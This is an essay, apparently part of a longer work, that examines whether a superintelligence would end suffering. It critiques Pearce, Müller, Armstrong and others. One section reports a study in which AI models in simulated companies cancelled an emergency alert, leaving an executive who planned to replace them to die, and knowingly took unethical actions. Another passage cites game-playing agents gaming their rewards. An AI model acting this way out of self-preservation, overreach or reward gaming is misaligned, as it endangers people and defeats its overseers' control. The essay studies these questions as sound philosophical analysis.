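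The argument also conflicts with the rest of Pearce's programme. He wants posthumans to live on gradients of bliss, and writes that biohacking could make unpleasant experience "physically impossible" by removing its molecular basis. A mind altered in this way could not feel anyone else's agony. By his own standard, it would be unable to grasp a fact about the world, like the blind rationalists, and it would have lost the feeling that was supposed to make it act.

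This would not matter if all suffering had already ended. But Pearce's superintelligence is supposed to rescue whatever suffering creatures it can reach, perhaps on other planets, so some of its work would come after its own suffering had ended. He came close to the problem in the last slide of his 2011 talk, where he asks whether posthuman empathy will "consist entirely in sharing each other's joys". He could answer that posthumans would remember pain, keep records of it, or temporarily restore the capacity for it when they needed to. Memory would put them in the same position as the doctor. If they relied on temporary restoration, they would have to want to understand suffering before they felt any, so their motive would have to come from something other than feeling it.

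The burning hand is a weaker analogy than it looks. Much of the initial withdrawal is a spinal reflex that begins before the person feels pain, so it does not show that the badness of the experience moves the arm. More importantly, the only good way to end the pain of your own burning hand is to take it out of the fire, but someone who feels another person's burn can end the pain either by pulling that person out or by ceasing to feel it.

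### The evidence from mirror-touch synaesthesia

Pearce's best real-world example is mirror-touch synaesthesia. In the chapter, he writes that people with the condition are liable to feel a stab of pain "as acutely as you do" when they see someone cut themselves, and that the condition makes deliberate unfriendliness "in effect, biologically impossible". If he is right, some people already cannot understand another's pain without wanting to stop it.

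The slides of his talk cite a short paper by Michael Banissy and Jamie Ward, *Mirror-Touch Synesthesia Is Linked with Empathy* (2007). Banissy and Ward compared ten synaesthetes with twenty people without the condition. Participants reported where an experimenter was touching their face while they watched somebody else's face being touched. Synaesthetes were slower and made more mistakes when the two touches were in different places, which suggests that they really felt the touch they saw.

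Banissy and Ward also gave their participants the Empathy Quotient questionnaire. Synaesthetes scored higher on emotional reactivity, the tendency to respond emotionally to other people. They did not score reliably higher on social skills or on cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what others think and feel. This fits poorly with the argument that better understanding leads to more compassion. The study included only ten synaesthetes, so its estimate of the difference is imprecise. It also tested touch, not pain, and did not test whether the synaesthetes treated anyone better.

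Later studies disagree about whether mirror-touch synaesthesia is linked to heightened empathy. Banissy and colleagues (2009), whose paper Pearce cites, screened 567 people and estimated that about 1.6% had the condition. In *Mirror-Touch Synaesthesia Is Not Associated with Heightened Empathy, and Can Occur with Autism* (2016), Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues reported tests of what they described as the largest sample of mirror-touch synaesthetes to date. The autism finding is also relevant because Pearce treats "autistic" intelligence as the opposite of the mirror-touch kind. Ward, Banissy and a colleague defended the link in 2018 with new data and a new screening tool.

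The most favourable result for Pearce comes from Kalliopi Ioumpa and colleagues (2019), who looked at behaviour as well as questionnaires. They compared eighteen women who mirrored touch or pain with a similar number who did not. The synaesthetes gave away more in a game where each participant divided money between herself and another player. They also rated pictures of pain and touch as more intense, although their bodily responses were no different.

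This is some evidence that people who feel what others feel tend to be more generous. But the study was small, and sharing money with a player who is not in pain is very different from being unable to hurt anyone. None of these studies shows that synaesthetes feel another person's pain as strongly as that person does, or that they are incapable of deliberate cruelty.

Alice, a synaesthete quoted in Pearce's slides, says she has never understood how people can enjoy bloodthirsty films, since she can "not only not look but also feel it". Her remark suggests that she would find cruelty unpleasant, but she describes responding to the pain on the screen by looking away.

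### Psychopathy and personal distress

Psychopaths are the usual counterexample to the claim that understanding brings compassion. Pearce raises it himself, writing that "sociopaths" know their victims suffer and "just don't care". He replies that they know only that a victim is in pain, not what the pain is like.

Some research fits the first half of this description. Rebecca Richell and colleagues (2003) asked psychopathic prisoners to judge people's states of mind from photographs of their eyes, and found no general impairment compared with other prisoners. Their psychopathy was therefore not simply an inability to tell what others felt.

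A brain-imaging study by Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) provides more evidence about the second half. They showed eighteen psychopathic offenders and twenty-six other men films of hands touching each other affectionately, painfully or in other ways. When the men simply watched, the offenders had less activity in brain regions that are also active when people have such experiences themselves. When Meffert's team asked the men to try to feel what the people in the films felt, the difference became much smaller.

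Pearce could take some comfort from this. In everyday life, the offenders did seem to represent other people's feelings less fully than most of us do. But apparently they could do considerably better when they tried, and they didn't usually try. A superintelligence might likewise have the ability to share every feeling and seldom use it. (Brain activity is also only indirect evidence of what someone feels, so the study cannot settle how complete the offenders' understanding was.)

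Psychologists use a different term, "personal distress", when another person's suffering upsets someone who mainly wants the upset to stop. Daniel Batson and colleagues tested its effects in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981). Students watched a young woman called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. Some could leave after two rounds, while others expected to watch all ten.

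In one experiment, Batson's team used a placebo to influence how the students interpreted their own feelings. Among those who saw their reaction to Elaine as mainly distress, 75% offered to help when they would otherwise have to keep watching, but only 33% did when they could leave. Among those who saw it as mainly concern for her, 83% offered to help when they could leave and 58% when they could not, which is lower than one would expect. Each group had only about a dozen students, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

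The difference between distress and concern is still a serious difficulty for the burning-hand argument. Pearce needs a mind that feels others' pain as its own, which is closer to distress than to concern. Yet the distressed students tended to leave when they could. The others seem to have stayed because they cared about Elaine, and the argument was supposed to explain where caring comes from.

### Is the claim true by definition?

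Pearce can reply that psychopaths, torturers and students who leave the room either do not fully understand the suffering in front of them or stop understanding it when they turn away. By posthuman standards, he suggests, "perhaps we're all ignorant quasi-sociopaths". Even today's mirror-touch synaesthetes have cognitive limitations that keep them from working rationally for the well-being of all. On this view, a full-spectrum superintelligence would not have these limitations, so no evidence about human beings can show how it would behave.

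If every failure to help counts as proof of incomplete understanding, then "a mind that fully understands suffering will try to end it" is true by definition, like "a perfect driver never causes an accident." This protects the argument from counterexamples, but the statement about drivers can't be used to predict how many accidents there will be next year, and the argument can't be used to predict whether a superintelligence would try to end suffering.

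In places, Pearce's definition seems to contain his conclusion. He lists six features of full-spectrum superintelligence, including the ability to take other points of view and to tell the important from the trivial, and he concedes that what matters is "hugely contentious". Later he suggests that spreading extremely valuable experiences across the cosmos could be one criterion for such a mind. A mind that understood everything but did nothing would not meet that criterion, so it would not count as a counterexample.

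Readers noticed the problem when the blog Qualia Computing reprinted the passage as *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (Pearce, 2019). G Gordon Worley III commented that humans understand others with the same mental machinery they use to model themselves, but that a superintelligence might do it differently, in which case there would be no reason to expect empathy. The blog's author replied that an intelligence is not "full-spectrum" unless it can understand every subjective point of view at least as well as we can. He granted that a zombie AI could take over the world, and that a partly conscious superintelligence could also be extremely powerful.

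The reply preserves the claim about full-spectrum minds but concedes nearly all the worries a reader might have about other minds. An earlier post, Qualia Computing's *Empathetic Super-Intelligence* (2016), traces the dispute to what people mean by "intelligence". Those who care only about a system's outward behavior find talk of deep understanding irrelevant, while those who start from the reality of experience find it essential. Pearce calls intelligence a "folk concept" and thinks any definition of it is a stipulation.

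The argument makes a substantive claim, not just a definitional one, that nobody could feel pain fully and be indifferent to it. This may well be true of the person whose pain it is. If minds without this understanding of pain also turned out to be too weak to compete with minds that had it, that would be a discovery rather than a consequence of definitions, and Pearce would have a reason to expect full-spectrum minds to prevail.

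His own account of evolution counts against this, however. He says that natural selection has favoured egocentric bias for hundreds of millions of years, and he argues that selection will also favour minds that don't withdraw into private bliss over those that do. A mind that felt every pain in its neighbourhood might likewise lose out to one that could switch the feeling off. So even if complete understanding guaranteed compassion, somebody would have to make sure that minds acquired and kept that understanding.

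### Pearce's restatement in 2025

In September 2025 Pearce gave Raal a shorter version of the argument. He said that the badness of suffering is "self-intimating", meaning that anyone in agony knows at once that it is bad. In his view, a sceptic who denies that someone else's agony is really bad has limited access to the facts. If the sceptic could connect his brain to the sufferer's through a "reversible thalamic bridge", a link between the parts of the two brains that relay sensation, he would feel how bad the agony was and "act accordingly".

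Pearce then returned to the image of the fire, saying that a "notional God-like full-spectrum superintelligence" with access to every first-person perspective would figuratively pull every sentient being's hand out of it. He dropped the "perhaps" he had used in 2012, although "notional" still marks the superintelligence as hypothetical. He again compared it with mirror-touch synaesthetes, who, he said, experience others' pain as if it were just as bad as their own. The studies of synaesthetes do not support so strong a claim.

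The thalamic bridge is a better illustration than the burning hand, because it shows how one person might literally share another's pain. But if the bridge is reversible, the difficulty about escape returns, because the sceptic can stop his own pain by disconnecting it. He might well come away convinced that the agony was bad, and many people would then want to help. They would do so because they cared about the sufferer, since their own pain would already have stopped.

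Pearce told Raal that the hardest part of his case is explaining what it means for suffering to have a "built-in normative aspect". His explanation relies on the view that experience is the intrinsic nature of everything physical. He called this view a conjecture that may well be false, and said he did not want to tie the abolitionist project too closely to it. The project does not need this view, since people can decide to abolish suffering whether or not a superintelligence would, but the prediction that a superintelligence would do so is harder to separate from his theory of consciousness.

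### Why language models would not count as a test

Language models can write accurately and movingly about pain, which raises the question of whether they also act to prevent it. Aengus Lynch and colleagues came close to testing this in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study published by Anthropic. They gave models from several developers control of email and other systems in simulated companies. In the most extreme scenario, an executive who intended to replace the model was trapped in a server room with dangerously little oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help.

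Most of the models were willing to cancel the emergency alert in at least some runs. Elsewhere in the study, models often acknowledged in their written reasoning that an action was unethical and took it anyway. Lynch and colleagues stressed that the lethal scenario was extremely contrived, and the results are little guide to how often models would act this way in ordinary use. They do show that a system can correctly describe an action as harmful and still choose it.

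Pearce would not accept this as evidence against him, because he denies that digital computers are conscious. On his view, a language model that describes agony does not represent it in the sense his argument requires. He had already said that unfeeling machines could behave well or badly towards sentient beings, and he would count the models in the study among them. For the same reason, he could not count a model that raised the alarm every time as evidence in his favour.

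## The argument that a superintelligence would discover that suffering is bad

Pearce expects a superintelligence to end suffering because it would feel other beings' pain as its own. Other writers reach a similar conclusion without relying on empathy. They argue that it is a fact that suffering is bad, and that a mind intelligent enough to discover the facts of physics would discover this one too and act on it.

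Jonatas Müller's *Arguments against the Orthogonality Thesis* (2013) made this case on LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded. The reception was mostly unfriendly. One commenter told him that the idea came up there from time to time and that people tended to consider it "a trivial error".

### Jonatas Müller's argument

Jonatas Müller started from what people can be certain of. We might be living in a simulation, in which case even our physics could be wrong. But a person with a toothache in a simulation really feels the ache, even if there is no tooth. Müller held that the person also knows directly that the ache is bad, and that no knowledge is more certain than this.

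He thought that people cannot verify the value of anything else in the same way. If we ask why survival is good, he believed, the answer always refers to somebody's good or bad feelings, now or later. Survival would be good in a paradise but bad in a hell. Masochists seem to like pain, but he replied that they like it only in particular settings and don't regularly put their hands into boiling water.

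He concluded that because feelings are physical events, good and bad are part of the physical world, and anyone who values other things for their own sake is mistaken. He defined a general superintelligence as one that surpasses humans in every domain, so he expected it to surpass us in philosophy too, reach these conclusions easily and act on them. He also argued that personal identity is an illusion, so a superintelligence would take what he called, after Pearce, a "God's-eye view" and give its own feelings no special weight.

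He claimed only that superintelligent agents would not choose bad goals if left to themselves, which is a narrower conclusion than his title suggests. He accepted that people could build a machine that did nothing but make paperclips, and that human error could force a superintelligence to behave unethically. He called this the gravest existential risk we face. Yudkowsky could have accepted much of this, since he was worried about what people might build by mistake.

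The argument has three steps:

1. Moral realism: some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, and "suffering is bad" is one of them.
2. Discovery: a superintelligence would come to know this.
3. Motivation: knowing it would make the superintelligence try to end suffering, whatever else it wanted.

The argument works only if all three steps hold. Someone who thinks each step is 70% likely, given the ones before it, should think the conclusion is about 34% likely.

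### Is it a fact that suffering is bad?

The most careful reply came from a commenter called Carl, who restated the argument before criticising it. Jonatas Müller accepted the restatement but preferred to speak of good and bad feelings rather than pleasure and pain.

Carl pointed out that people also feel anger and a sense of fairness directly, so being felt directly does not set pleasure and pain apart. Jonatas Müller answered that an angry person can be certain of the anger but not of its cause, which is in the outside world, whereas the badness of a toothache does not depend on its cause.

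This reply is reasonable, but it creates a problem for his own view. People with toothache can be certain that it hurts and that they want it to stop. Whether other people's toothaches exist, and are just as bad, is a question about the outside world. He accepted part of this, and suggested that someone who was 100% certain of their own feelings and 95% certain of everyone else's might give their own 5% more weight. But a small discount for uncertainty does not solve the problem, because people with toothache can be certain only that it is bad for them, and the argument works only if it is bad from every point of view.

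Carl also asked why valuing other things should count as an error. Someone could equally say that, because evolution built us to reproduce, every activity that does not maximise the number of our descendants is a mistake, and we would not feel obliged to agree. Another commenter wanted to know more about the future despite not expecting much pleasure from it, and saw no need to justify that desire further.

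Moral realism is a respectable position. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies the nature of moral claims, accepted or leaned towards it. But a moral realist need not be an abolitionist. Many realists believe that justice and honesty also matter in themselves, and some would accept a good deal of suffering for their sake. The argument supports abolitionism only if it is also true that suffering matters enough to justify ending all of it.

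### Would a superintelligence find out?

Carl doubted that intelligence would settle the matter. Some philosophers assert that only experiences have value and others deny it, and he asked how more working memory or faster thought would resolve the disagreement.

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain as most people do, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He knows that Tuesday's pain will hurt just as much and that he will be the one who feels it. Parfit thought him irrational, and most people would agree, but the man has made no mistake about the facts and his preferences need not contradict each other. If seeing what is wrong with him takes something besides logic and evidence, a mind could excel at both and still not see it.

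Jonatas Müller's account also allows that a superintelligence might fail to discover that suffering is bad. He wrote that an unconscious machine could not know directly that pain is bad. It would have to infer this from living creatures and their culture, or deduce it from scratch, "if this be even possible". Otherwise it might conclude that there are no moral facts, and he supposed that it would then have no logical reason to do one thing rather than another. So although his argument does not rely on empathy, it works best, like Pearce's, for machines that can feel.

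### Motivational internalism

Suppose that suffering is bad and that a superintelligence knows it. As one commenter objected, it still might not care.

Motivational internalism, the view that sincerely judging something bad necessarily gives some motive against it, would help to close this gap. Externalists disagree. They think a person can sincerely judge something bad and be entirely unmoved, so any motive has to come from elsewhere, such as sympathy or a wish to be good. An externalist can therefore believe someone who calls factory farming wrong but feels no reluctance to support it, whereas an internalist doubts that this person means it.

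If externalism is right, a machine could learn that suffering is bad and be no more moved to act than if it had learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Its makers could give it a standing desire to do whatever is right, and the discovery would then strongly influence what it does. But its benevolence would depend on what its makers had managed to build into it, and not on its intelligence alone.

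Pearce does not need internalism in quite the same way, because he thinks pain itself motivates whoever feels it to act. Someone who only knows that another creature is in pain lacks that motivation, so Jonatas Müller needs internalism or something like it.

Ordinary versions of internalism are too weak to support this argument. Many internalists say only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. Many also allow other desires to outweigh the moral motive. A machine with a strong desire to make paperclips and a slight reluctance to cause suffering might well go on making paperclips even if doing so caused suffering.

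Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, draws a related distinction between two forms of moral internalism. Modern internalists usually mean something like "if I call an act right, I am partly claiming that it motivates me". The argument about superintelligence requires the view that what is right motivates every mind that understands it, for which the article coins the name "universalist moral internalism".

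Even the ordinary form of internalism is a minority view among metaethicists. In the survey that Dung cites, 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism and 45% towards externalism. If metaethicists' views on internalism and realism were unrelated, about 27% would accept both internalism and realism, as the argument requires. The true figure is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to be externalists.

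Jonatas Müller replied to his critics that a mind's motives ought to follow its reason. He said humans often fail at this because evolution gave us primitive motives and a weak capacity for reasoning, but a far more intelligent mind, perhaps able to modify itself, should not have the same trouble. A commenter argued similarly that an AI that improves itself has to value rationality, so it would not ignore a good argument, including one for morality. The commenter said such an AI could fail to be moral only if no good arguments for morality existed, or if it understood them and they still did not motivate it.

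The critics had the second possibility in mind, and one of them thought Jonatas Müller had ruled it out by definition. If "rational" means doing what is ethically good, a rational superintelligence will be good. But nobody has shown that a superintelligence would be rational in this sense, and making it so would be as hard as making it friendly. This criticism seems right. A superintelligence must be good at reasoning from evidence, but the dispute is about whether it must also act on moral truths.

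### Armstrong's defence of the orthogonality thesis

Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute defended the orthogonality thesis in a way that avoids most of these questions. His paper, *General purpose intelligence*, is only loosely a reply to Jonatas Müller, since a 2012 draft predates the LessWrong post. But the draft cites an earlier essay by Müller in connection with "convergence", the view that all superintelligences that humans design would end up with one of a small set of goals.

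In the published version of *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Armstrong explained that he was leaving moral realism aside because nobody can currently settle it by observation. He was asking the mainly empirical question of which motives people could put into a machine. He used "intelligence" to mean only the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of situations.

One of his arguments in the draft concerns an oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions, and does so accurately. A less intelligent agent with any goal could ask the oracle what each of its possible actions would lead to, then choose the one that best serves its goal. If the agent wanted to cause as much suffering as possible, the two together would amount to a superintelligence with that goal. Someone who thinks such a superintelligence is impossible has to say that nobody could build the oracle, perhaps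 because it would discover that suffering is bad and start lying or refusing to answer.

Armstrong also argued that people with immoral goals who suspected that their AI might become moral would use every trick they knew to prevent that. For convergence to be true, all of them would have to fail. He quoted an online commenter who asked how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

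These arguments work well against the claim that a superintelligence must be moral, but they are less helpful for judging how likely a moral one is. In the published paper, Armstrong acknowledged that his arguments do not prove that people could build highly intelligent machines with almost any final goals (the things an agent wants for their own sake), though he thought they made this more likely. He therefore defended a weaker thesis about machines that people could build, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on what an agent's final goals could be.

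A commenter on the draft suggested how he could be wrong. A mind may need philosophical ability to improve itself beyond a certain point, because it has to solve confusing problems that nobody can state precisely. Since philosophers dislike arbitrariness, "the ultimate philosopher" might decide that every goal is arbitrary except seeking pleasure and avoiding pain. Every mind that got past that point would then share this goal.

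Armstrong replied that nobody knows enough about how philosophy works to rule this out or to call it likely. Another commenter asked why an agent with a definite goal would care whether the goal was arbitrary, since giving it up would not help to achieve it. The proposer answered that humans don't have definite goals, and that evolution might produce only agents like us, which have to find their goals through philosophy. This is probably the best argument for convergence in the exchange, but it would apply much less to a superintelligence whose makers had given it a precise goal than to one that began with vague, human-like motives.

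### Müller and Cannon, and Häggström's reply

The academic philosophers Vincent Müller (no connection with Jonatas Müller) and Michael Cannon later argued in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) that the usual case for fearing superintelligence is flawed. In their account, the case has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They thought both premises could be true, but only if "intelligence" meant something different in each.

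Müller and Cannon argued that an AI that escaped our control would need general intelligence like ours, which includes the ability to ask whether a task is worth doing. They compared such an AI to a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war, while a foot soldier only looks for good ways to follow orders. They argued that the orthogonality thesis is true of intelligence like the foot soldier's, which they called instrumental.

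Müller and Cannon illustrated the problem with an imaginary superintelligent program that plays the board game Go. People who fear such a machine suppose it could realise that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Yet they apparently suppose it could not realise that stabbing people hurts them and that it should therefore avoid doing so. Müller and Cannon considered this distinction arbitrary.

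They did discuss the possibility that the machine would see what was right but have no motive to do it. They accepted that this might happen, but said that anyone who relied on this possibility would have to defend it, and would then no longer need the orthogonality thesis. This reply seems too quick, because a superintelligence that knows its goals are wrong and pursues them anyway is just as dangerous, whichever premise people use to argue that we should fear it.

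Müller and Cannon conceded that AI with only instrumental intelligence might do catastrophic damage, and that they could be wrong about the rest of their argument. They also did not predict that a superintelligence would set out to end suffering. They thought there were some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically, and that a superintelligence might accept them.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that a superintelligence could certainly reflect on its goals and might sometimes do so, but would rarely change them. Suppose an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals. Because its goal is still to make paperclips, it judges both by how many paperclips they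 would produce, and by that standard keeping its present goal is nearly always better.

Häggström agreed with Müller and Cannon that the Go program could work out that killing everyone would reduce the world's total of pleasure minus suffering, but he disagreed about what it would do with that knowledge. He expected it to respond, in effect, "Yes, but so what", because its goal is to win at Go.

Häggström then set out three assumptions that would together prove him wrong: an objectively true morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and learning it compels the agent to act on it. These closely match the three steps of Jonatas Müller's argument. Häggström called the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He was sceptical of it but thought it should be given a probability above zero.

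He also admitted that his case was partly circular. He had assumed that an AI can keep a goal like making paperclips however intelligent it becomes, which is false if the Tall Order holds. His reasoning about paperclips therefore shows what would happen if intelligence did not bring moral motivation, without establishing that this is so.

Häggström added, crediting Armstrong, that superintelligences might drift towards one of several goals, more than the single goal of a true morality but far fewer than the orthogonality thesis allows. Designers would then have to make sure that an AI started out close enough to a good goal.

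Even if the Tall Order is true, humans might not survive. Häggström pointed out that if the true morality requires maximising pleasure, a superintelligence that followed it would have strong reasons to turn us into utilitronium.

### Dung on what internalism promises

Häggström treats internalism as one of the assumptions that would make a superintelligence moral. Dung argued that internalism would not make a superintelligence moral even if it were true. He granted, for the sake of argument, the strongest form of internalism, which holds that everyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it.

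Dung asked readers to imagine an amoralist, such as a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives good advice but has no inclination to behave morally. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, only that the professor sincerely judges anything to be wrong. Dung concluded that internalism is about when to call something a moral judgement, and can't be used to predict how a moral education will affect a professor or a machine.

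If a superintelligence announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, strong internalism likewise implies that it did not sincerely mean what it said, which Dung called "not comforting".

A defender of the argument could answer that such a machine has failed to grasp a moral fact, and so is not really superintelligent. Its failure would then be one of discovery rather than motivation. But on Dung's reading of the internalists, the professor's judgements fall short because they don't motivate him, which has nothing to do with his intelligence. Similarly, the machine might still be better than us at engineering, strategy and predicting what moral philosophers will say. As the Arbital article points out, refusing to call it intelligent would not make it less powerful.

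Dung also gave a reason to think that an AI system's ability does not determine its goals. Many current systems learn by reinforcement, in which a training process rewards some results and the system gets better at producing them. Developers can choose almost any reward. Game-playing systems have often found ways to collect points without playing as their designers intended, for instance by moving in circles indefinitely, and their skill did not lead them to pursue a more sensible goal.

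Dung acknowledged that this evidence is limited, since nobody knows whether developers could train a system to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks using any reward they liked, and his reasoning may not carry over to systems trained in other ways. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suggested in 2020 that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If Railton is right, AI systems might usually become more responsive to moral considerations as they become more capable, though an immoral superintelligence would still be possible. Dung's conceptual argument does not rule this out, and probably only experience with more general systems will settle the question.

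### The recent forum version

*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, a more recent forum post, gives a short argument against the weakened thesis in Armstrong's published paper. The argument assumes moral realism. More intelligent agents tend to have more true beliefs, so they should tend to have more true moral beliefs. Believing that something is wrong is a good reason and a motive not to do it, so superintelligent agents are likely to be moral.

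The word "likely" improves on Jonatas Müller's version, because a single imaginable paperclip maximiser no longer refutes the argument. The poster also conceded more than Müller did, accepting that a superintelligence that wants only paperclips may be possible and that a strong form of externalism would block the argument. Under one of the two defences of the step from belief to motive, other motives could still outweigh the moral one, so even a perfectly rational superintelligence might not be moral.

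One commenter objected that the argument does not justify the word "likely". Intelligence might make true moral beliefs somewhat more common, and such beliefs might make good behaviour somewhat more common, but two weak tendencies are not enough to make good behaviour likely. An AI might become able to disempower humanity long before either tendency had much effect.

Another commenter raised a problem that would remain even if every step were sound. If moral realism is true and we are wrong about the moral truths, the correct ones "could look nearly arbitrary" to us. Abolitionists are confident that a superintelligence would conclude that suffering is bad because they are already confident that it is. A mind that understood ethics better than we do might agree, or might conclude that suffering matters less than they think.

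## The Singularity Institute's case that intelligence does not bring benevolence

Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known critic of the idea that a superintelligence would work out what is right and do it. He believed it himself in his teens, and for several years he wanted people to build such a mind as fast as they could, partly because, like the abolitionists, he hoped it would end pain.

### What Yudkowsky first believed

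Yudkowsky was seventeen when he announced his new essay, "Staring into the Singularity", to a transhumanist mailing list in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996). The essay offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. Two weeks later, a member of the list asked how he could be so sure, and he replied in *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996) with reasons for his earlier claim that "the Powers [superintelligent beings] will be ethical".

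People usually want one thing for the sake of another. In Yudkowsky's example, someone crosses a room to get a tissue so they can blow their nose and stop an itch. The chain ends there because evolution made itching unpleasant, but he did not think this justified anything. A mind that questioned all its goals would therefore look for one that justified itself, which he called the Meaning of Life. He expected this goal to be the same for everybody, as a correct explanation of consciousness would be. In his view, if this goal could override the ones its builders had given it, a superintelligence would be ethical.

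Yudkowsky considered whether the Meaning of Life might be an experience such as pleasure, in which case he thought everyone's pleasure would count. Jonatas Müller made a similar argument seventeen years later. But Müller and Pearce think that a person in pain knows directly that the pain is bad, whereas Yudkowsky used an unpleasant itch as an example of a goal with no justification. He predicted that a superintelligence would do whatever turned out to be right, and he left open whether that included ending suffering. He added that if human lives had no objective meaning, ethically speaking he did not care "if we get ground up for spare atoms".

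This attitude rested on an argument like Pascal's wager. If there are real moral values, a superintelligence will probably discover them. If there are none, a world in which it kills everyone is no worse than any other, so nobody loses by building it. Looking back in 2008, Yudkowsky thought he had confused what is right with what would persuade every possible mind. If moral truths exist but do not motivate every mind that learns them, a superintelligence could know them and still kill everyone, which would be a great loss.

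In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999), Yudkowsky wrote that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors". He explained what this meant in practice in an email, *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999), to a correspondent who wanted to delay the Singularity until he could become superintelligent himself, since any other superintelligence would have him at its mercy. Yudkowsky answered that if such minds were hostile, only the first person to become one would survive, and nobody had better than a one in a hundred chance of being that person. He added that delay made a war with self-replicating nanomachines more likely. Between those machines and a superintelligence, he wrote, "I'll take my chances on the benevolence of the Power." By then he was treating its benevolence more as a bet than as a conclusion.

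Yudkowsky openly wanted to end suffering. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) listed cruelty, despair, pain, terror and torture among the evils he was working to stop, "All of it. Permanently." In a later edition of "Staring into the Singularity", he similarly says that he has had enough of torture chambers, disease and world hunger, and that people can end them. (The earliest copy that a commenter on LessWrong's *Timeline of Major Eliezer Yudkowsky Publications* could find dates from 2000, so this passage may not be in the original.) But he wanted more than freedom from pain. In the *Principles* he hoped for endless growth for every human being, and dismissed "a sterile round of endless physical pleasures".

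### How he changed his mind

Yudkowsky's view had partly changed by April 2001, when he revised the *Principles*. He recalled a time when he was sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical". He still thought this was probably true, but he no longer claimed to know whether being super-ethical would look anything like kindness or love to us. He thought that if superintelligences broke us up for atoms, perhaps they would be right, and we would agree if we were clever enough to follow their reasoning.

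In the same month, the institute released Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length essay on how to make an AI benevolent. He argued that an AI's psychology could differ greatly from a human's, and that the differences depended partly on its designers' decisions. People therefore had to build benevolence into it. He did not want to impose benevolence as a set of rules, though. In an email to a journalist, published as *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines* (2001), he summed up friendliness as "what the AI *wants* to do".

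*What is Friendly AI?* (2001), an introduction to the theory, republished on Ray Kurzweil's website, defines a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity, rather than as one that ends suffering. The *Principles* describe a version based on volition, in which a superintelligence might respect the choices "of all sentient minds". Such a superintelligence would presumably relieve the pain of anyone who wanted relief, which covers much of what abolitionists mean by involuntary suffering, but it is less clear what it would do for animals such as fish.

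Few researchers thought there was a problem to solve. In the *Wired* article *Making HAL Your Pal*, McCullagh (2001) asked the computer scientist Alon Halevy about the essay. Halevy replied that building a reasonably intelligent system was so hard that making it friendly would be easy by comparison.

Yudkowsky continued the story in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008). He wrote that in 2001 he had recommended Friendly AI only as a precaution, and had kept finding new justifications for the plan he already had. He was not sure that a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips. He changed his mind while writing a science fiction story about a physical effect that had no thoughts or feelings but forced a particular outcome, somewhat as gravity forces water downhill. He already knew that human intelligence and natural selection produce unlikely results, and with this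 third example he saw what they had in common. Each "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible", and he called anything that does this an optimization process.

He thought the word "goal" had misled him because it suggests somebody who wants something. People expect a person to reconsider, or to notice that their makers meant something else, but they don't expect this of a physical effect. He also realized that the AI he had designed in 1997 would have killed everyone and turned everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use".

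He could not remember which year this happened, but it was probably 2002, 2003 or early 2004. He places it after a paper he wrote in 2002, and by May 2004, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he was apologising for the word "superintelligence" and saying that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. In another post from 2008, *Beyond the Reach of God*, he traced his mistake to a feeling that everything would be all right in the end. These are his own recollections, written to teach his readers a lesson about stubbornness, and he admits that people who were there had already corrected him once. However, his emails from 1996 and 1999 confirm his description of his early views.

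### Expected value and an agent that counts paperclips

The institute was slow to publish its reasoning in a form that outsiders could check. In 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel complained in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that he had skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear logical argument, and that anyone who wanted one had to construct it themselves. The central step in the institute's argument comes from standard decision theory and is fairly short.

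*My Naturalistic Awakening* describes an agent with two parts. A model predicts what each possible action would lead to, and a utility function gives each outcome a score. An agent that chooses consistently picks the action with the highest expected value:

EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* is an outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome if the agent takes the action, U(o) is the outcome's score, and Σ means adding up over all the outcomes. If the agent learns a new fact *e*, it replaces P(o | a) with P(o | a, e), the probability given that fact as well. U(o) stays the same, because the score depends only on the outcome. An agent that knew everything would predict each action's outcome perfectly, but would still rank the outcomes by the same scores.

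Suppose an agent scores outcomes by the number of paperclips in them. It needs iron ore, and can dig in an old quarry or in a marsh full of animals. The quarry offers a 90% chance of a million paperclips and a 10% chance of none, so its expected value is 900,000. The marsh offers an 80% chance of 1.5 million and a 20% chance of none, so its expected value is 1,200,000 and the agent chooses it.

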